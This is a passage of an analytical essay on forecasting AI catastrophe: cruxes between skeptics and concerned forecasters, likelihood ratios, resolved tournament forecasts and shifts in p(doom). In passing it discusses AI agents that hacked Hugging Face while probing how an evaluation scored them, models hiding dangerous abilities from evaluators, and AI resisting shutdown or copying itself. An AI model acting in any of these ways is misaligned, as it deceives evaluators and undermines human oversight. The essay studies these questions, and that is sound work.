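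A later deadline would separate these two teams quite well. Kokotajlo's team thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within about ten years. If they give it 60% by 2035 and a doubter gives it 5%, its arrival by then would favour their view by a factor of 12, and its absence would favour the doubter's by about 2.4. A later deadline would not resolve everything between the skeptics and the concerned group. One of their questions was about economic growth up to 2070, and participants couldn't agree whether very fast growth would be a good or bad sign.

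A near-term question can still inform a forecast for 2100 if it tests a belief that the forecast depends on. In follow-up interviews, two skeptics said they expected limited gains from training AI on text, but would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data much as people do. Researchers could look for that ability in the next few years, and the result would matter to someone who mainly doubts that AI will ever become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

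### Questions that come true only technically

A forecasting question has to be precise enough for someone to judge whether the event happened. The worry behind it is usually vaguer, so the question is a proxy, and like the proxies developers train on, it can fail to match what people care about.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defying powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may imagine a harmless incident that happens to meet the criteria. Wesley, a concerned participant, said his forecast on the evaluators' question varied "massively" depending on what would count as resisting shutdown.

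Suppose Ann and Bob agree that an alarming case of resistance would be ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and that a trivial case would be equally likely either way. They differ only about how common each kind is:

| | Alarming case, if catastrophe is coming | Alarming case, if it isn't | Trivial case, either way | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 2% | 5% | 3.6 |
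| Bob | 2% | 0.2% | 20% | 1.1 |

A "yes" alone would more than triple Ann's odds and hardly change Bob's. But if the event happened, they would also read about what the system did, and both could apply the ratio they already agree on, either ten or one. Ambiguous wording therefore distorts what people say in advance more than how they react to the event. That is still a serious problem for a method that ranks cruxes by what people say in advance.

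Sometimes most of a question's value depends on one phrase in it. The study asked whether, by 2030, there would be a language model that never describes violence, whatever the input, and still performs well across a wide range of tasks. If the answer were yes, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 8%. The criteria required robust theoretical reasoning to show that the model would never describe violence. Several participants said this requirement was what mattered to them, because meeting it would mean people had come to understand language models much better, whereas blocking violent text with a very good filter would achieve almost nothing they cared about.

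Another question was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which included hacking without human direction. By that definition, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 counted as power-seeking, although METR concluded that they were mostly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

A panel of judges can rule out technicalities like these, but then people have to trust the panel. Experts chosen by the concerned group were to decide the question about a solution to the alignment problem, and the median skeptic wouldn't have changed their forecast either way.

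### Surprises that arrive together

The study tested each question separately, so it can miss pairs that matter only in combination. Suppose Ann gives catastrophe a 10% chance and has two questions: whether evaluators will find dangerous abilities in a leading model, and whether models can hide such abilities from evaluators. She gives each an even chance of a "yes" and thinks the answers are independent. Her forecasts would be:

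| | Evaluators find dangerous abilities | Evaluators find none |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't hide them | 18% | 2% |
| Models can hide them | 4% | 16% |

If models can't hide their abilities, Ann worries more when evaluators find something. If they can, she worries more when evaluators find nothing, because she thinks a model that shows its abilities openly is probably not trying to deceive anyone. The answer to the first question alone would move her forecast only to 11% or 9%, and the answer to the second alone would leave it at exactly 10%. Both answers together could move it anywhere from 2% to 18%.

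The first question scores 0.17% of the maximum on the study's measure of value of information and the second scores zero, so a researcher choosing questions one at a time would discard both. Together they score 9.5%, slightly more than the concerned group's best single question.

The same gap in the data makes it hard to say what would persuade the skeptics. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% and gives the group's median answers would go to 1% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, to 1% if AI swung an election on its own initiative, and to 1.3% if AI caused two escalating disasters. If these are independent pieces of evidence, all three together would take her to about 57%. If all three are evidence of the same thing, that AI seeks power, she might stop not far above 1%, and the study's results are consistent with either outcome.

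Asking about every combination would take too long. The 37 questions make 666 pairs, and at ten minutes each they would take one person 111 hours, more than the median skeptic spent on the whole project. Participants could pick out the important pairs by asking, for each question, what else they would need to know to tell whether the answer was good news. Ann's table comes from asking that about the evaluators' report.

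### Whether people know their own cruxes

Someone who names a crux is making a claim about what causes their own belief, and people are often wrong about that. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position could have affected their choice.

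Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a reason that wasn't the real cause. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

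Bob may similarly say that his doubts about AI catastrophe depend on whether tests can expose a deceptive model, when he really doubts it because the idea sounds like science fiction to him. If a model then fools its testers, he will probably find another reason for doubt, and he won't be lying either time. Imagining the test result beforehand may not help much, because he would predict his reaction using the same mistaken belief about why he doubts.

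Some evidence from the study suggests that people's lists of cruxes were incomplete. The median concerned participant said that a US law requiring tests before deployment wouldn't change their forecast at all. Yet three concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project and gave the political response to AI as the reason. One of them, who went from 21% to 18%, wrote of regulation, "I did not really include this as part of my original model." The participant may have just thought of something new, and an explanation given after a change of mind can be as unreliable as one given before it, so this isn't clear evidence of confabulation.

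Choosing stockings is also a poor model for making a forecast and spending 80 hours defending it in writing. Someone who has worked through an argument step by step probably knows more about why they believe its conclusion than a shopper knows about why they have a snap preference, but it would take experiments to find out how much more.

Researchers could test forecasters' cruxes with the experimental design in *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), a political science preprint. Fact-checking reliably changes people's beliefs but hardly affects their attitudes, and the preprint argues that this may be because the corrected beliefs weren't important to those attitudes. Its experiments use a language model to find out which belief each participant describes as central to an attitude. Each participant then receives, at random, a factual argument against that belief, an argument against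 another relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or a placebo. If people's stated reasons were pure invention, the first argument should affect the attitude no more than the second.

### Disputes about what counts as evidence

Some people may know exactly why they disagree and still have no way to settle it. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that people can resolve an ordinary argument because they share many background beliefs and ways of checking claims. He called a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between those underlying commitments. For example, two people might agree on all the biology of a fetus and still disagree about abortion because one believes the fetus has an immortal soul. Fogelin thought rational argument couldn't resolve such a disagreement, although one person might still persuade the other by different means.

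Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that people who start with little in common can build shared ground by working out smaller points together as they talk. Richard Feldman objected in 2005 that people can also give reasons for and against their basic commitments. If those reasons are balanced, both people can suspend judgment, which he counted as a rational resolution. Suspending judgment works better for a philosophical claim than for a forecast, because someone who suspends judgment about AI catastrophe still has to decide what to do about it.

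The dispute over AI has some of the features Fogelin described. Blake, a skeptic, quoted a researcher's remark that people in most fields can check a theory by observation or mathematics, but that arguments about AI risk allow neither. Blake saw this as a reason to give those arguments little weight. The concerned group was more willing to rely on them, and another theoretical argument won't settle how much weight theoretical arguments deserve. CSET also points out that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, so probability may not always be the best tool. Anyone who rejects probabilities here can't use the study's measures of a crux.

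Kokotajlo's team, which wrote *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, describe their disagreement in similar terms. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, calls the main difference "paradigmatic". His team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and soon surpass the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor assume. The team adds that its strongest response to them is everything it has written, which suggests that no single premise would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, includes a section on why it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

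Still, this disagreement doesn't seem as deep as the one about souls. Skeptics and concerned participants both said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would count as evidence, and they differed mainly over how much to believe before seeing any. They could also make the dispute over standards partly empirical by checking how often long theoretical arguments about new technologies have proved right. The greater difficulty may be that, if the concerned group is right, the demonstration that convinces everyone could come too late to be useful.

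### What the search still achieves

Scientists who have finished adversarial collaborations usually value them, but seldom because one side won. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Participants rarely abandoned their original theory, although some said both sides had shifted a little. The most common benefit was a better understanding of the problem. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Everyone who replied came from a project that had been published or was close to publication, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is.

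Searching for a crux exposes disputes that are only about words. Isch and colleagues note that scholars can argue for years while using the same term to mean different things. Narayanan, Kapoor and Kokotajlo's team had to define "strong AGI" before they could see how similar their near-term predictions were.

The search can also show which premise two people really disagree about. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about several outcomes by 2100 separately:

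| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| People's misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 2% | 4% |

The skeptics were more worried than the concerned group about misuse making life much worse. The two groups differed most, by factors of 600 and 300, about what AI would do without anyone intending to kill everybody. Ann and Bob could argue about "AI risk" without noticing that they agree about most of the ways people might misuse it.

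People who name a crux also make a commitment that others can check later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively. According to a comment on the forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an earlier interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People may well disagree about whether a given product meets that description, but that question is much easier to argue about than whether "AI will be transformative". The two teams say they are working together on measures that would show early which of their futures is coming.

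### Agreeing on what to do

Forecasters don't always need the same probability to support the same action. A measure that removes a share r of the risk, at a cost C, is worth taking if

p > C / (r × L)

where L is the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose L is $8,000 trillion, which counts each of eight billion lives at $1 million. Safety audits that cost $10 billion and remove 1% of the risk are worth paying for at any probability above about 0.01%, so the median skeptic at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20% should both want them. A long halt to AI development that costs $40 trillion and removes half of the risk is worth it only above 1%, and there they should disagree. All these costs and effects are invented, but real measures also differ enormously in price.

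Several skeptics in the 2023 study sounded ready to act. Blake put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes when describing the other group because he considered himself concerned too. Another skeptic called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". The skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to name the need for caution about very dangerous possibilities, even unlikely ones, as one of the best arguments for worry. But the two groups may agree less than these remarks suggest. Gus called a 1% risk high, but most of the skeptics put existential catastrophe well below 1%, and none of them said how much they would pay to reduce it.

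The two teams' joint article in Asterisk is more specific. They agree that:

- developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine systems during and after training
- whistleblowers and outside researchers need stronger protection
- governments need enough technical expertise to follow what AI companies are doing
- nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres
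- rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it

Most of these measures are much less burdensome than a halt, which isn't on the list. Many would be useful in either future. For example, an audit can find an ordinary security flaw as well as a hidden goal. The teams also agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help manage the effects of deployment. Kokotajlo's team accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so the two teams may want very different rules if such systems arrive.

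## What resolved forecasts have shown

Events have not yet shown which camp to trust, which makes it harder to choose between those rules. A few dozen forecasts from 2022 have since resolved, as has a well-known disagreement about a mathematics contest, but they are better evidence about how fast AI is improving than about how dangerous it is.

The largest batch of resolved forecasts comes from the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants and 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared the forecasts with the outcomes. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate tournament groups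 differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's third percentile.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians.

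| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal score at the olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts as judges of AI progress. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than a single surprise, with a combined ratio between 2 and 4.

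The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but they were more accurate only on AI, so the results don't support generally believing specialists who say their field is about to advance quickly.

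The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The experts were both more worried about AI and better at predicting its progress, but this may have had little effect on the correlations because the accuracy scores cover all 38 questions, only a few of which were about AI. The test would also probably have missed a correlation much below 0.15, even if all 169 participants had answered every question.

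### The olympiad forecast

The median expert in the tournament predicted that an AI system would first win an olympiad gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2035. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

In November 2021, while arguing about how smoothly AI would improve, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely AI was to be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the 2025 contest. Christiano expected fairly steady progress, which should make large surprises rare. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were harder to rule out. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his own forecast as less than 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%.

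The medal therefore favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two, or one bit of evidence. Christiano had said in advance that Yudkowsky would deserve this much credit. He also wrote that his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, from 30% to 50%. Both changes roughly double the odds, which is consistent with one bit of evidence.

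Yudkowsky's forecast was not a strong prediction of the result, since his stated minimum was only about one in six. Christiano had given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither system solved that year's hardest, the sixth. More importantly, a gold medal provides no evidence about an AI system's goals or whether people can correct it.

The result can affect a forecast of catastrophe indirectly, through beliefs about how suddenly AI will improve. Suppose Ann thinks Christiano's and Yudkowsky's pictures of progress are equally likely, and gives catastrophe a 10% chance under the first and 50% under the second. Her overall forecast is 30%. After one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's picture, it rises to 37%. Bob, who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance under either picture, has no reason to change his forecast.

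### The 2023 cruxes in late 2026

Most of the questions in the 2023 study of skeptics and concerned participants don't resolve until 2030. For eight of them, the table gives each group's median probability that the event will happen, and the median probability of existential catastrophe that its members said they would hold if it did. The concerned group started with a median of 25% for existential catastrophe, and the skeptics with 0.1%.

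| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / skeptics) | Catastrophe forecast if it does (concerned / skeptics) | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, or an open Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Unresolved, with a claim to check |
| AI can reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines | 65% / 70% | 25% / 0.12% | Unresolved |
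| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | Unresolved |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Unresolved |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | Unresolved, but arguable |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 0.25% | Unresolved |
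| Enforced international agreements halt AI capabilities research for six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | Unresolved |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | Unresolved until a survey in 2030 |

The mathematics question may be the closest to resolving "yes". In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems. In October it published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and cautioned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The question resolves "yes" only if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy finds that the key pieces of a solution were identified by prompting an AI system.

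The skeptics gave a "yes" twice the probability that the concerned group did, so that result would count against them less than one might expect. It also shouldn't change many forecasts of catastrophe. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, while the skeptics' was 0.12% and 0.10%. On the study's measure of value of information, the question scored 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic.

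The coding question is similar. Both groups thought a "yes" more likely than not, and the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% whether the answer was yes or no. AI systems now write a great deal of working software, but "reliably" and "bug-free" set a high standard. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* showed how far short of it coding agents can fall.

The two groups disagreed most about required testing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers of the most powerful models report the results of their safety tests, but it didn't require them to test before deployment, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't count either. As evidence of who forecasts politics better, a "no" in 2030 will favour the skeptics by a factor of 4.5, and a "yes"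 will favour the concerned group by a factor of eight. Neither answer would be much evidence about catastrophe, since each group's median forecast of catastrophe was the same either way.

The break-in at Hugging Face bears on the questions about replication and about disabling a system, but it doesn't clearly settle either one. To resolve the replication question, an evaluator must conclude that leading models have all three abilities, in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it. Escaping from a badly isolated test isn't enough. For the question about disabling a system, the agents' hacking counts as power-seeking, but people could disagree about whether OpenAI was trying to disable the system the agents run on when it moved to contain them.

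So far, the results on these questions support neither camp. The questions also measure only what participants said they would think, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that there is little evidence on whether anyone makes accurate conditional forecasts.

### Why a good record may not carry over to 2100

In the 2022 tournament, the typical forecaster did no better than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians were still no more accurate than extending the trend.

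The no-change method would also give human extinction a probability of zero. It scored well by ignoring breaks from the past, and a catastrophe would be such a break. A person can score well in the same way, by assuming that dramatic events seldom happen within three years. That assumption is usually right, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often such events happen over a century.

The resolved questions also didn't test the beliefs that separate the camps. Someone can predict test scores from trends in computing power and data, but predicting catastrophe also requires views about what goals AI systems will have and whether people will regain control after a serious failure. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed most on how likely a trillion-dollar failure is to lead to a permanent loss of power, and no question about that step has been resolved.

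Faster progress should still matter somewhat to a skeptic, because it leaves more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. Suppose Bob thinks that powerful AI will arrive in 2080 and carry a 0.005% risk of catastrophe each year from then on. His forecast for 2100 is 0.1%. If surprises like the olympiad result persuade him that it will arrive in 2040 instead, his forecast triples to 0.3%, but the concerned group's 20% is still more than sixty times higher.

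Long time horizons are a separate problem for forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues cite earlier work by Philip Tetlock and others, in which experts forecasting slow changes in world politics beat simple base rates over 25 years on at least some types of question. The experts were much less accurate over 25 years than over two years or less. A forecast made in 2022 for 2100 covers 78 years, about three times the longest period in that comparison, and no one knows how accurate forecasts are that far ahead.

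The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09. Such results could show which group understands the pace of AI better. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead differ from others in their views on extinction.

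### Whether forecasts have moved

The institute's own surveys seem to show the two groups getting closer. Between 2022 and 2026, the median expert's probability that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 fell from 12% to 5%, even though AI had improved faster than the experts expected. The median superforecaster's probability rose slightly, from 2.13% to 2.4%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 5.6 to 2.1.

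But the expert medians come from different panels. The 2022 panel included researchers who study existential risk, and a panel with fewer of them would give a lower median even if nobody had changed their mind. The later survey also came just before the incidents of summer 2026. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median researcher's answer moved the other way, doubling between 2023 and 2024. Measuring whether opinion has shifted requires asking the same people the same question twice, which rarely happens.

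The 2023 study did this over two months. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. One of the six had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of one, which is not clearly a more optimistic view. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting a corrected typo. The two groups' ranges never overlapped. The highest forecast among the skeptics and the lowest among the concerned participants were 3% and 4% at the start, and 2% and 2.4% at the end.

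Well-known individuals have often given much the same number for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, used to put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10%. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that it was 10% to 20% within 30 years. In a more recent BBC interview that Harford quotes, he called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Such small changes may reflect the interviewer's question as much as any change of mind. Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate, but had done so by May 2022, before any of these results were in.

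In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He thinks AI is already "smart" enough in one sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but that it gets confused, makes things up and is poor at acting on its own. On that view, another high exam score is weak evidence that AI is about to take over most office work.

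Alexander's median estimate is that ten years after that point, AI could eliminate humanity without people having a plausible chance of stopping it. That would put the point of no return in the 2040s. In 2023 the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045. These estimates come from different people answering different questions, but three years of surprising progress don't seem to have made worried forecasters' dates much earlier.

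### Who moves after hearing the case

Newcomers to the subject seem to change their minds more easily. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions for 35, and then took audience questions for another 13. Kestin also raised objections, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

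The survey asked how likely it was that AI, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. That is close to asking about the default outcome, so the answers should be higher than a p(doom) that allows for regulation. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

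| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew more about the subject arrived no more or less worried than the others, so the differences between them appeared during the evening. Those who had heard only a little about it also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, but the fall among experts comes from two people.

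The study reports that the overall rise fits its best hypothesis 3,734 times better than the hypothesis that upward and downward changes were equally likely. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the best hypothesis was set to match the proportion of upward changes in the data. Still, 29 of the 35 people who changed their answers moved upward, which chance explains poorly. But this shows only that the event changed people's answers. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and some of the audience may have felt they should report more worry after hearing him, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody surveyed them again weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

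Under the martingale property, nobody should have expected the Harvard talk to leave them more worried on average. A single talk can't show whether the audience broke this rule, because everybody heard the same arguments, and if those were better than expected, it was reasonable for most people to move the same way. A fairer test would also have similar newcomers hear an equally skilled skeptic. If their worry fell by about as much as the Harvard audience's rose, the Harvard result would be better evidence of how newcomers respond to a speaker than of how strong either side's case is.
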